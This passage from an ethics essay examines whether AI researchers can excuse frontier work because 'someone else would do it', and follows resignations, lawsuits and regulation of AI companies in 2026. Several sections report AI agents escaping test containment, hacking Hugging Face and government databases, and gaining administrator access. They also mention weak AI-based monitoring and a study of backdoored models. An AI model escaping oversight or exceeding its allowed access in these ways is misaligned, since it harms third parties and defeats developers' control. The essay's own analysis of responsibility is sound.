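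An early sign of real cooperation would be one government using the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident with its own country's AI. A stronger sign would be both countries telling each other where their largest data centres were, and satellite pictures confirming the lists. A trial inspection of a civilian data centre would show whether inspectors could learn enough without learning military or commercial secrets. Engineers from each country could also try to break the other's chip-monitoring devices. If the engineers failed, both governments would have more reason to trust the devices.

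Other findings would make an agreement look less feasible. If both governments came to fear losing control of AI and still refused to allow inspections of even civilian sites, distrust would probably be too deep for an agreement. If a large training site were found after staying hidden for years, there would be less reason to hope that inspectors can detect cheating from satellite images and power records. A dangerous model trained on a few hundred ordinary chips would be the worst finding, because inspectors would have little chance of finding the next one.

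## The researcher who says someone else would do it

Governments say they cannot hold back on AI while a rival continues, and many researchers say something similar about their own work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, but he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," as Fortune (2023) reported.

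A researcher who says someone else would do it is making the replaceability argument, that doing harmful work adds no harm if someone else would otherwise do it. This can be true even if advanced AI is not inevitable. For example, governments might be able to halt AI development altogether, while a company could still replace one engineer within a month.

Hinton's excuse is probably half true. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularized backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. Several other researchers worked it out independently. But Hinton also kept studying neural networks through long periods when most of the field thought them a dead end, and in 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition program that changed many people's minds. Somebody else would very likely have done this eventually, but if it had taken them five years longer, the world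 would have had that much more time to prepare for advanced AI.

### A job in a weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams invented the best-known example of the argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them all. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The older man replies that the research will go on without George, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

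A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total effect on everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he objected even more to how easily utilitarians reach it. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. George has built his life around certain commitments, and utilitarians expect him to drop them whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would have better effects overall.

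Williams's reply explains why George may refuse even if refusing changes nothing. Without something like it, the existence of unscrupulous people would create a duty to join them, and the less scrupulous they were, the stronger the duty would be. But the reply doesn't settle how bad an outcome must be before it outweighs integrity. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim probably should. If George could delay a weapon that would kill millions by taking the job, refusing it would start to look like Jim refusing to shoot.

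The older chemist's argument also has a practical weakness, because George would slow the weapons only by working badly. He would have to do so for years without his colleagues noticing or his own opinions changing. One chemist's refusal could not eliminate the job, but a government could, and Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme by the time Williams published the example.

### Who fills the vacancy

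In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill uses replaceability to give careers advice, applying the argument to good work as well as bad. Somebody who takes a job at a charity may only be doing what another applicant would have done, while somebody who takes a lucrative job and gives away much of the salary makes donations that a replacement probably would not. MacAskill considers extending this to morally controversial jobs. He concedes that the paper is "consequentialist in flavour" but argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. This is hard to deny, since even Williams thought consequences were relevant.

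A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre replies that the harm done in a lucrative job can far exceed the donations. It quotes a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." This compares a whole industry's harm with its pay, and MacAskill could reply that each banker should consider only the difference they make themselves. The post argues more convincingly that people deceive themselves, because they tend to feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for harm they share with others. An AI researcher is being inconsistent if they take full credit for making a model safer but excuse making it more powerful because someone else would have done it anyway.

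The replaceability argument also usually ignores where the replacement comes from. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises the simple comparison between one worker and the next for leaving out the chain of replacements that follows. Suppose a researcher turns down OpenAI, which hires someone from Google instead. Google then hires someone from a university, and the university may leave the post empty. OpenAI has lost almost nothing, but the world has one fewer person building frontier AI. If the replacement comes from a group that works on AI safety, the refusal may even do harm. So somebody else can fill a particular job even when the total work on frontier AI falls by most of what the researcher would have done.

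80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity founded by MacAskill and Todd, did a lot to make the argument popular. In 2015 it published a partial retraction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. The article says that showing a job has little impact requires a much more detailed analysis, like the one the charity had done for doctors. It suggests asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and adds that people who are very well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable.

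AI companies' pay suggests that they don't consider their best researchers easy to replace. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which would be odd if people nearly as good were available. But if coming first is worth a trillion dollars, even a researcher who is only slightly better than the next candidate could be worth that much. In that case, the company evidently still thinks the slight difference between them matters.

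### Small parts of a large harm

A researcher who isn't replaceable can still say that one person's part in a project of hundreds is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover discussed both excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

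Glover concluded that a person who does a hundredth of the acts that cause a harm has caused a hundredth of it, even if nobody could detect that part on its own. This refutes the excuse that a contribution is too small, but not the replaceability argument, because if another bandit was waiting to take the same beans, staying home would have left the villagers no better fed. Glover thought the replaceability argument could sometimes succeed, but that people who use it tend to forget side effects, such as the example they set and the work's effect on their own character.

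Derek Parfit was less willing to excuse replaceable people. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither person changed whether the victim died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

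This argument works well against a researcher who says the other 499 people in the laboratory would have finished the project anyway. It is harder to apply to a replacement the company never hired, because both of Parfit's killers fired and this person has done nothing yet. Parfit says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If every researcher had a willing substitute, that group would have to include people who had never worked in AI. In practice the supply of substitutes is limited, so Parfit's principle does apply to the present staff of the frontier companies taken together.

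Another of Parfit's five mistakes is ignoring very small chances. An engineer would make this mistake by neglecting a one-in-a-million chance per day that some part of a nuclear reactor will fail and cause a catastrophe. With many reactors, each containing many such parts, the world will soon have run that risk a million times.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) responds to the claim that buying one chicken has no effect on farming. Suppose the butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. Any given purchase will probably change nothing, but it has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so on average it causes one more chicken to be farmed.

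Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that some harms have no such trigger point, so there may be no act on which the outcome depends. Mark Budolfson has added that real supply chains contain slack, and a shopper who knows this may have good reason to think the chance of triggering an order is much lower than the average suggests. Both objections are sound, but neither helps someone who doesn't know where the trigger points are, as is usual for a person working on a long research project.

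In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that people can have a reason to act even when the result doesn't depend on what they do. Their act can still help to bring it about, as long as the result might fail because too few people do the same. A vote in a landslide is an ordinary example. This seems right about many good causes, including resignations, but it doesn't show how strong the reason is when helping means giving up a career.

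### Nine hours

An example with invented numbers shows how much replaceability can excuse. A laboratory of 500 equally productive researchers will take five years to build advanced AI. If one of them left, the laboratory would hire a replacement who is 90% as productive. By staying, the researcher therefore adds only a tenth of their 0.2% share of the laboratory's output, or 0.02%. Over five years, that brings advanced AI forward by about nine hours.

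Suppose that each day sooner that AI arrives adds one in 100,000 to the chance that it kills all eight billion people, because there is less time to make it safe. Arriving a day sooner then causes 80,000 expected deaths, and arriving nine hours sooner causes about 29,000. Suppose instead that the danger is the same whenever AI arrives, but that each day sooner saves 50,000 lives through better medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, so this assumes that AI would quickly prevent just under a third of deaths. The researcher who stays then saves about 18,000 people.

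| | Nobody would fill the job | Replacement is 90% as productive |
|---|---|---|
| **Time by which the researcher speeds the project** | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| **Expected deaths, if speed is dangerous** | 292,000 | 29,000 |
| **Expected lives saved, if speed is safe** | 183,000 | 18,000 |

Being replaceable removes nine-tenths of the stakes here, but the remaining tenth is still more than is at stake in almost any decision people make at work. Even if the replacement were 99% as productive, nearly 3,000 lives would depend on the choice.

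Whether staying kills people or saves them depends on facts that experts dispute. If both assumptions are true, staying causes about 11,000 more deaths than it prevents. If each day adds less than about one in 160,000 to the risk, the medical benefits outweigh the added deaths. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, who thinks faster AI could save billions of lives, presumably puts the added risk below that. In Gan's illustrative model of three labs, by contrast, each extra day of slowing down reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one in 2,200. At that rate, the researcher's nine hours would cause 1.3 million expected deaths. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and people who care about that will want a much stronger case for speed.

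The example makes the researcher's effect look more regular than it is. If chips limit progress more than staff do, one more researcher adds less than a five-hundredth. If another company is going to finish first, speeding up this one may matter only through the ideas that rivals copy. Saving nine hours will probably not move a launch from Tuesday to Monday, but occasionally it will let someone catch a fault before a long training run instead of after it, which saves weeks. Exceptional researchers may speed up a project by months.

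A researcher might also object that "29,000 expected deaths" is misleading, because one person's choice will in all likelihood kill nobody. The chance that these nine hours cause the catastrophe is about one in 270,000. But several thousand people do this kind of work, and they are in the position of Parfit's engineers. If each of them ignores a risk of that size, together they ignore a risk of one or two per cent.

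### Three resignations

Jacob Coxon resembled the researcher in this example unusually closely. He spent about three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, helping to make models more capable. Most of the well-known people who had left AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his announcement that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought AI was plainly speeding up and that nobody had it under control, though no single event had persuaded him.

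Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it would, because pressure to race forces companies to cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify continuing. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to call his warning a marketing stunt, as people often do when AI companies talk about extinction, although he did keep shares in OpenAI.

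Coxon told TIME that he "definitely" regretted his earlier work, though he added that the world had looked very different three years before. He had talked to many colleagues before leaving, and most agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. He said they stayed because of a kind of resignation. They had accepted that the race was happening, so they concentrated on trying to do their own part safely. CTech reports that he ended his announcement by asking other researchers whether they should really do that "because 'it's happening anyway'".

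Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, was only partly right to complain that Coxon never explained what anybody was supposed to do about the danger. Coxon's post said that preventing a global race might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models. He also told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to use their powerful internal models to speed up the next ones, but he didn't say how to get them to agree.

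Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team more quietly about two weeks earlier, and wrote about it after Coxon's post. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. This is almost exactly George's dilemma, but the replaceability argument has more force in a safety team, where a careless replacement might miss an important fault, than in a pretraining team, where one may do the job nearly as well.

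Benton's way out was to take a job at METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's data that autumn. He argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that the public will not demand a slowdown while it cannot see what the companies are doing. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to report near misses, and he hopes METR can show that outside checks are possible. He also writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

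David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks after Benton's post. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked. He called his colleagues clever people who tried to make good choices, but said the company was not taking enough care as it rushed between launches.

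Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations and airlines, where several independent safeguards prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson later told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

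Like Rotblat in 1944, all three left a project that continued without them, but unlike him, they were free to explain why. The nine-hour example counts only the loss of a resigning researcher's work and leaves out any effect the announcement has. Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher, but that researcher will not publish a warning that gets over 150 million views.

### Bengio's letter

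Yoshua Bengio trained some of the people who now work at the frontier companies, and his research on deep learning made their work possible. Bengio (2026) asked them to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published by the newsletter Transformer on 8 October. He did not claim to have behaved better himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

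The letter says that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. Bengio also rejects the two usual reasons for hurrying, that China must not get there first and that each company trusts only itself to do it morally. He thinks the evidence shows that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. Altman and Amodei had just given speeches much like his to the UN Security Council, where Altman said, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replied that the heads of the companies were not acting as if they believed that.

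Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". His interest in recruiting is a reason to read his argument with some caution, but LawZero also answers the practical objection that researchers who leave have nowhere to go. Like Anthropic, though, LawZero is trying to build powerful AI because it expects to do so more safely than others would. It has no shareholders to satisfy, which removes one source of pressure, but useful discoveries could still leak to companies that are racing.

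The letter is most persuasive to people who make models more capable. If Bengio is right about the risk, each departure helps, even if it delays progress by only hours. The letter is less persuasive to people who work on safety, whom it mainly addresses, because the benefit of their leaving is much less obvious.

### The case for staying

Bengio admits there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than anyone outside. A researcher at Anthropic can study a model months before the public sees it and change how the company trains it. An outside researcher may have to wait for its release and then work without the weights.

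Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and managed Benton there, is the clearest example of someone who shares the critics' fears but stays. The day after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's reply that "Jacob is correct". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one.

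Staying makes sense if Hubinger's work reduces the risk by more than his presence adds to it, even though it sounds mad to many people. Most of that 10% doesn't depend on him. In the invented example, a researcher who speeds the project by nine hours adds about one in 270,000 to the risk, and good safety research could plausibly outweigh that. In 2024 Hubinger led a study in which researchers trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, a result every AI company could learn from.

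But safety work may also speed up AI development. Customers will not buy a model that ignores their instructions, so research that makes models obedient also makes them easier to sell. A respected safety team can help a company recruit staff and reassure governments. These effects are hard to estimate, and the people who know most about them have salaries and shares that depend on the answer. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning gives them good reason to ask an outsider to check their estimates.

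People who stay can also stop a company from getting worse. If everyone who worries about extinction resigns, the people who don't worry will make the decisions. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, said that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior people are generally more concerned, according to The Washington Times (2026). Coxon thought OpenAI had many more employees who were there only for the money or had never really thought about the stakes. Anthropic might become more like that if its worried employees left.

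Researchers can also warn the public without resigning, as more than a thousand employees of frontier companies did when they signed the statement on pacing in July. Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss by publicly agreeing with it while still working at Anthropic. But they spoke up only after he had quit, so the people who leave and the people who stay may need each other.

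Warnings inside a company are less reliable. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed some warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. But Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Employees had to design those tests, run them and report a result that was unwelcome to the sales department.

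These arguments make a good case for staying in some jobs, but they do little to justify the excuse Hinton described. Hubinger's reason for staying has to be that he does the work better than a replacement would. A pretraining researcher who says someone else would do the job just as well is claiming to make no difference, which leaves only the salary and the interest of the work as reasons to stay. To avoid lowering their standards a little every year, safety researchers could decide in advance what would make them leave, such as the company releasing a model over their written objection.

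### Did leaving change the companies?

There is little evidence that resignations change how AI companies behave. The clearest success was limited to OpenAI's exit agreements. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, although refusing put his vested shares at risk. After Vox reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI released most former employees from them and removed the terms from its exit papers. Kokotajlo later started the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have influenced the debate about pacing, and Coxon told TIME that he wanted to do similar work.

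On larger matters, OpenAI did not obviously move in the direction its departing staff wanted. In 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. The company broke up its AGI Readiness team that October when its leader resigned, and in February 2026 it disbanded Superalignment's successor after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four more senior people in safety, alignment and ethics who had left by August.

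Departures probably weaken safety teams, and weakened teams probably lead to departures. Leike said he left because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*), so the team was in trouble before he went. Departures may still have made things worse for those who remained. Kokotajlo spoke that summer of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (Fortune, 2024).

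People who resign don't always stop building frontier AI. Leike went to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over safety. Anthropic has probably pushed other companies to be more careful in some respects, but it has also become a strong competitor to them. No other resignations in AI have been as consequential, and people who study the race still disagree about whether they made the world safer.

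Attention to resignations has grown. Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his post warning that "the world is in peril" got about a million views in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference more to the political mood than to the argument, which was much the same as before. Resignations over other issues can attract less notice. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, quit on "principle" in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

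Companies did change what they said soon after Coxon left. Amodei called for a slowdown within a week, and the White House accord followed before the end of the month. The pressure from Coxon's departure may well have helped, since many people in Washington shared his post. But Amodei's own reasons were the faster pace of AI and the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been just as pressing if Coxon had stayed. Robinson's essay is even less likely to have caused the cancelled launch, because people were discussing that decision in print on 29 September, several days before the essay appeared.

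Employees have had their most dramatic effect when they threatened to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter asking for him back, according to Gizmodo. They said they might move to Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The employees were not campaigning for safety, and many had shares whose value depended on him, but the board could not have replaced 96% of the company's staff.

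The argument that someone else would do the work is therefore much weaker for a group of researchers than for one of its members. In the invented laboratory, each departure delays the project by nine hours. If all 500 researchers left and the company found 500 replacements who were 90% as productive, the project would take nearly seven months longer. But the company could not find them, because most of the people best able to do the work would have just left, and the rest already work for rivals. A researcher who thinks that quitting alone would be pointless could promise to quit if 200 colleagues made the same promise, so that nobody would have to give up a salary until enough people had joined to make a difference.

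## The responsibility of companies, investors and governments

Thousands of people help to build frontier AI, and many more fund it, buy it or have the power to regulate it. If it causes a disaster, the engineers can blame their executives, the executives their competitors, and the investors a government that set no rules. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

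### People, organisations and overseers

Thompson thought that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Blame therefore depends on power and knowledge, and the people involved can deserve different amounts of it. He thought that two common approaches, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

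Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, discusses the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. An oil rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. It is easier to find out who skipped a particular precaution while drilling the well than who caused the whole spill, and perhaps no single person did. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen which team would neglect which procedure, because some faults are so common that any competent manager should expect them.

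When an organisation causes enormous damage, each person involved may have made only a modest mistake, so their combined blame may not match the harm. Some philosophers conclude that the organisation itself must bear the rest of the blame. Philip Pettit argues that an organisation can be responsible for something even when none of its members is.

Suppose, for example, that three managers agree to run a dangerous test only if the test environment is secure and the monitoring works, and they vote on each condition separately. The first manager thinks both conditions are met, the second trusts only the environment, and the third trusts only the monitoring. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the test goes ahead even though two of the three managers think it is unsafe. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to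 conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases. In this example, the managers chose the voting rule, and either of the two who thought the test unsafe could have objected to the result.

Thompson accepts that governments should sometimes punish organisations, but not that they should punish organisations alone. If they do, a reckless manager and a careful clerk bear the same blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long debate about whether blaming a whole group is fair to members who did no harm.

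Thompson's own solution is that after an organisation fails, investigators should find out who did what, and named overseers should then be appointed to watch for faults and correct them. If it fails again, people will know whom to blame. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming nobody. It concluded that there had been a "failure of imagination", from which nobody could tell whose job needed to change.

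### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

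Bonta adds that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during testing. This can have a good reason, since testers cannot find out how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But removing them makes a secure test environment much more important.

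The complaint partly follows Thompson's advice. Bonta blames OpenAI for specific failures of containment and monitoring rather than for the dangers of AI in general, and points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But he says much less about individuals. He blames a company culture that puts growth before safety and sues only the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may name later.

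Florida sued Sam Altman personally in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses Altman and OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings. Florida is also suing five OpenAI companies and wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The total could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

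The state is also suing under public nuisance law, which courts have applied before to harms caused by many companies. California cities and counties used it against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, and did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall. Three companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

American courts do not accept common practice as a complete defence, so OpenAI could not rely solely on the argument that its rivals test models in much the same way. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tugs carried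 radios at the time, but an appeal court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by replying to subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited documents. If true, this worsens the problem of many hands, because outsiders cannot divide the blame without knowing who made which decision. Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing.

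### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October it sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

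The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. The ban on deception is an awkward way to make AI safer, because it lets the FTC punish a company that breaks a promise to test carefully but not one that never made the promise. The ban on unfair practices is more useful. It covers practices likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Reckless testing might qualify, although the FTC would have to show harm to consumers as well as to companies such as Hugging Face.

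Anthropic told investors that it expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. The company and the government have been in conflict since February, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but in September an appeals court upheld the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This conflict does not show that the FTC's inquiry is improper, but action against one company does little to stop a race, because its competitors can carry on.

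### What the companies have accepted

David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety when they signed the White House accord. They accepted a duty to take certain precautions, but did not accept blame for past incidents or agree to pay for future ones. Thompson observes that political leaders who publicly take responsibility for a failure usually suffer few consequences. Similarly, the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it.

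The accord does include something close to Thompson's named overseers, a board committee that must make sure the company fixes its problems. Somebody outside the company would still have to hold the committee to account. Trump said he would choose a person to oversee the agreement and suggested a group of about ten to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In October his Super Intelligence Force, which the head of the FTC co-chairs, announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the cause.

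Anthropic has been much more open about the danger in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns of risks to humanity's existence and says that its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe. According to Nolan, it also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

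American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and a thorough warning also protects a company from shareholders who later claim that it misled them. Investors who read the warning can decide not to buy the shares, but other people have no similar way to avoid the risks of AI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus.

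Anthropic's founders present the share sale as a step towards making AI safer, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Whether or not they are right, publishing the warning about runaway AI is better than hiding the danger. But it also means that Anthropic's shareholders could not claim after a disaster that they had not been warned.

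The warning about insurance also raises a problem for regulators. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* argued in September that governments should license frontier AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance, as they do in other dangerous industries. If no insurer can cover the worst case, requiring full cover would amount to a ban. Governments could limit how much cover a company needs, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957, but the public would then pay for any damage above the limit.

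### "Competition forced us"

The companies' best defence is that competition gives them no choice. This has some merit, because a company that slows down alone may achieve little. A company with rivals therefore deserves less blame for racing than a monopolist that took the same risks.

Still, competitive pressure falls short of compulsion. In criminal law, duress can excuse somebody who acts under a threat of death or serious injury, but not somebody who fears losing customers. It usually does not excuse people who recklessly exposed themselves to the threat either. AI companies have created some of the pressure themselves. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and it chose to sign some contracts that require minimum payments even if demand falls, which makes it harder to slow down.

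Bengio rejects the defence. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he told the Security Council. "They can." The companies can clearly slow down as a group. A single company can also slow down, but its rivals might overtake it.

The defence also leaves most of California's allegations unanswered, because it is about speed and they are mostly about containing and monitoring tests. A company would not fall behind its competitors by noticing that hundreds of agents have escaped. Even a short delay seems manageable, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced one.

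Competition does not excuse lobbying against rules that would bind every competitor. In the earlier example of two firms, both do better if they both slow down than if they both race, so a firm that felt trapped should welcome a law that slowed them both. A company that opposes such a law may expect to win the race, or it may think that the danger is small, that the law is badly written, or that it would help foreign rivals. Any of these could be a good reason, but the company would then be choosing to oppose the law, and should defend that choice.

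### Lobbying for and against rules

*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) gives a rough estimate of $1.2 billion for AI lobbying in 2026. The total does not show what the money was for. Companies that lobby Congress must disclose how much they spend and which issues they raise, but not which side they take.

Political donations are more revealing. Leading the Future, a campaign fund launched in 2025, began with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman donated personally, and later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. The fund says it wants one set of national rules instead of different rules in each state. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law and ran for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February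 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

Much of the dispute is about whether Congress should override state laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to do so, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A company can reasonably prefer one national standard to fifty state ones. But if Congress overrode state laws without passing a national law of similar strength, companies would share fewer rules and face more pressure to race.

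Companies that lobby for regulation may have selfish motives too. Chen describes concern that the largest laboratories will write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Legislators could reduce this danger by applying the strictest rules only to the most expensive training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway.

### What governments owe

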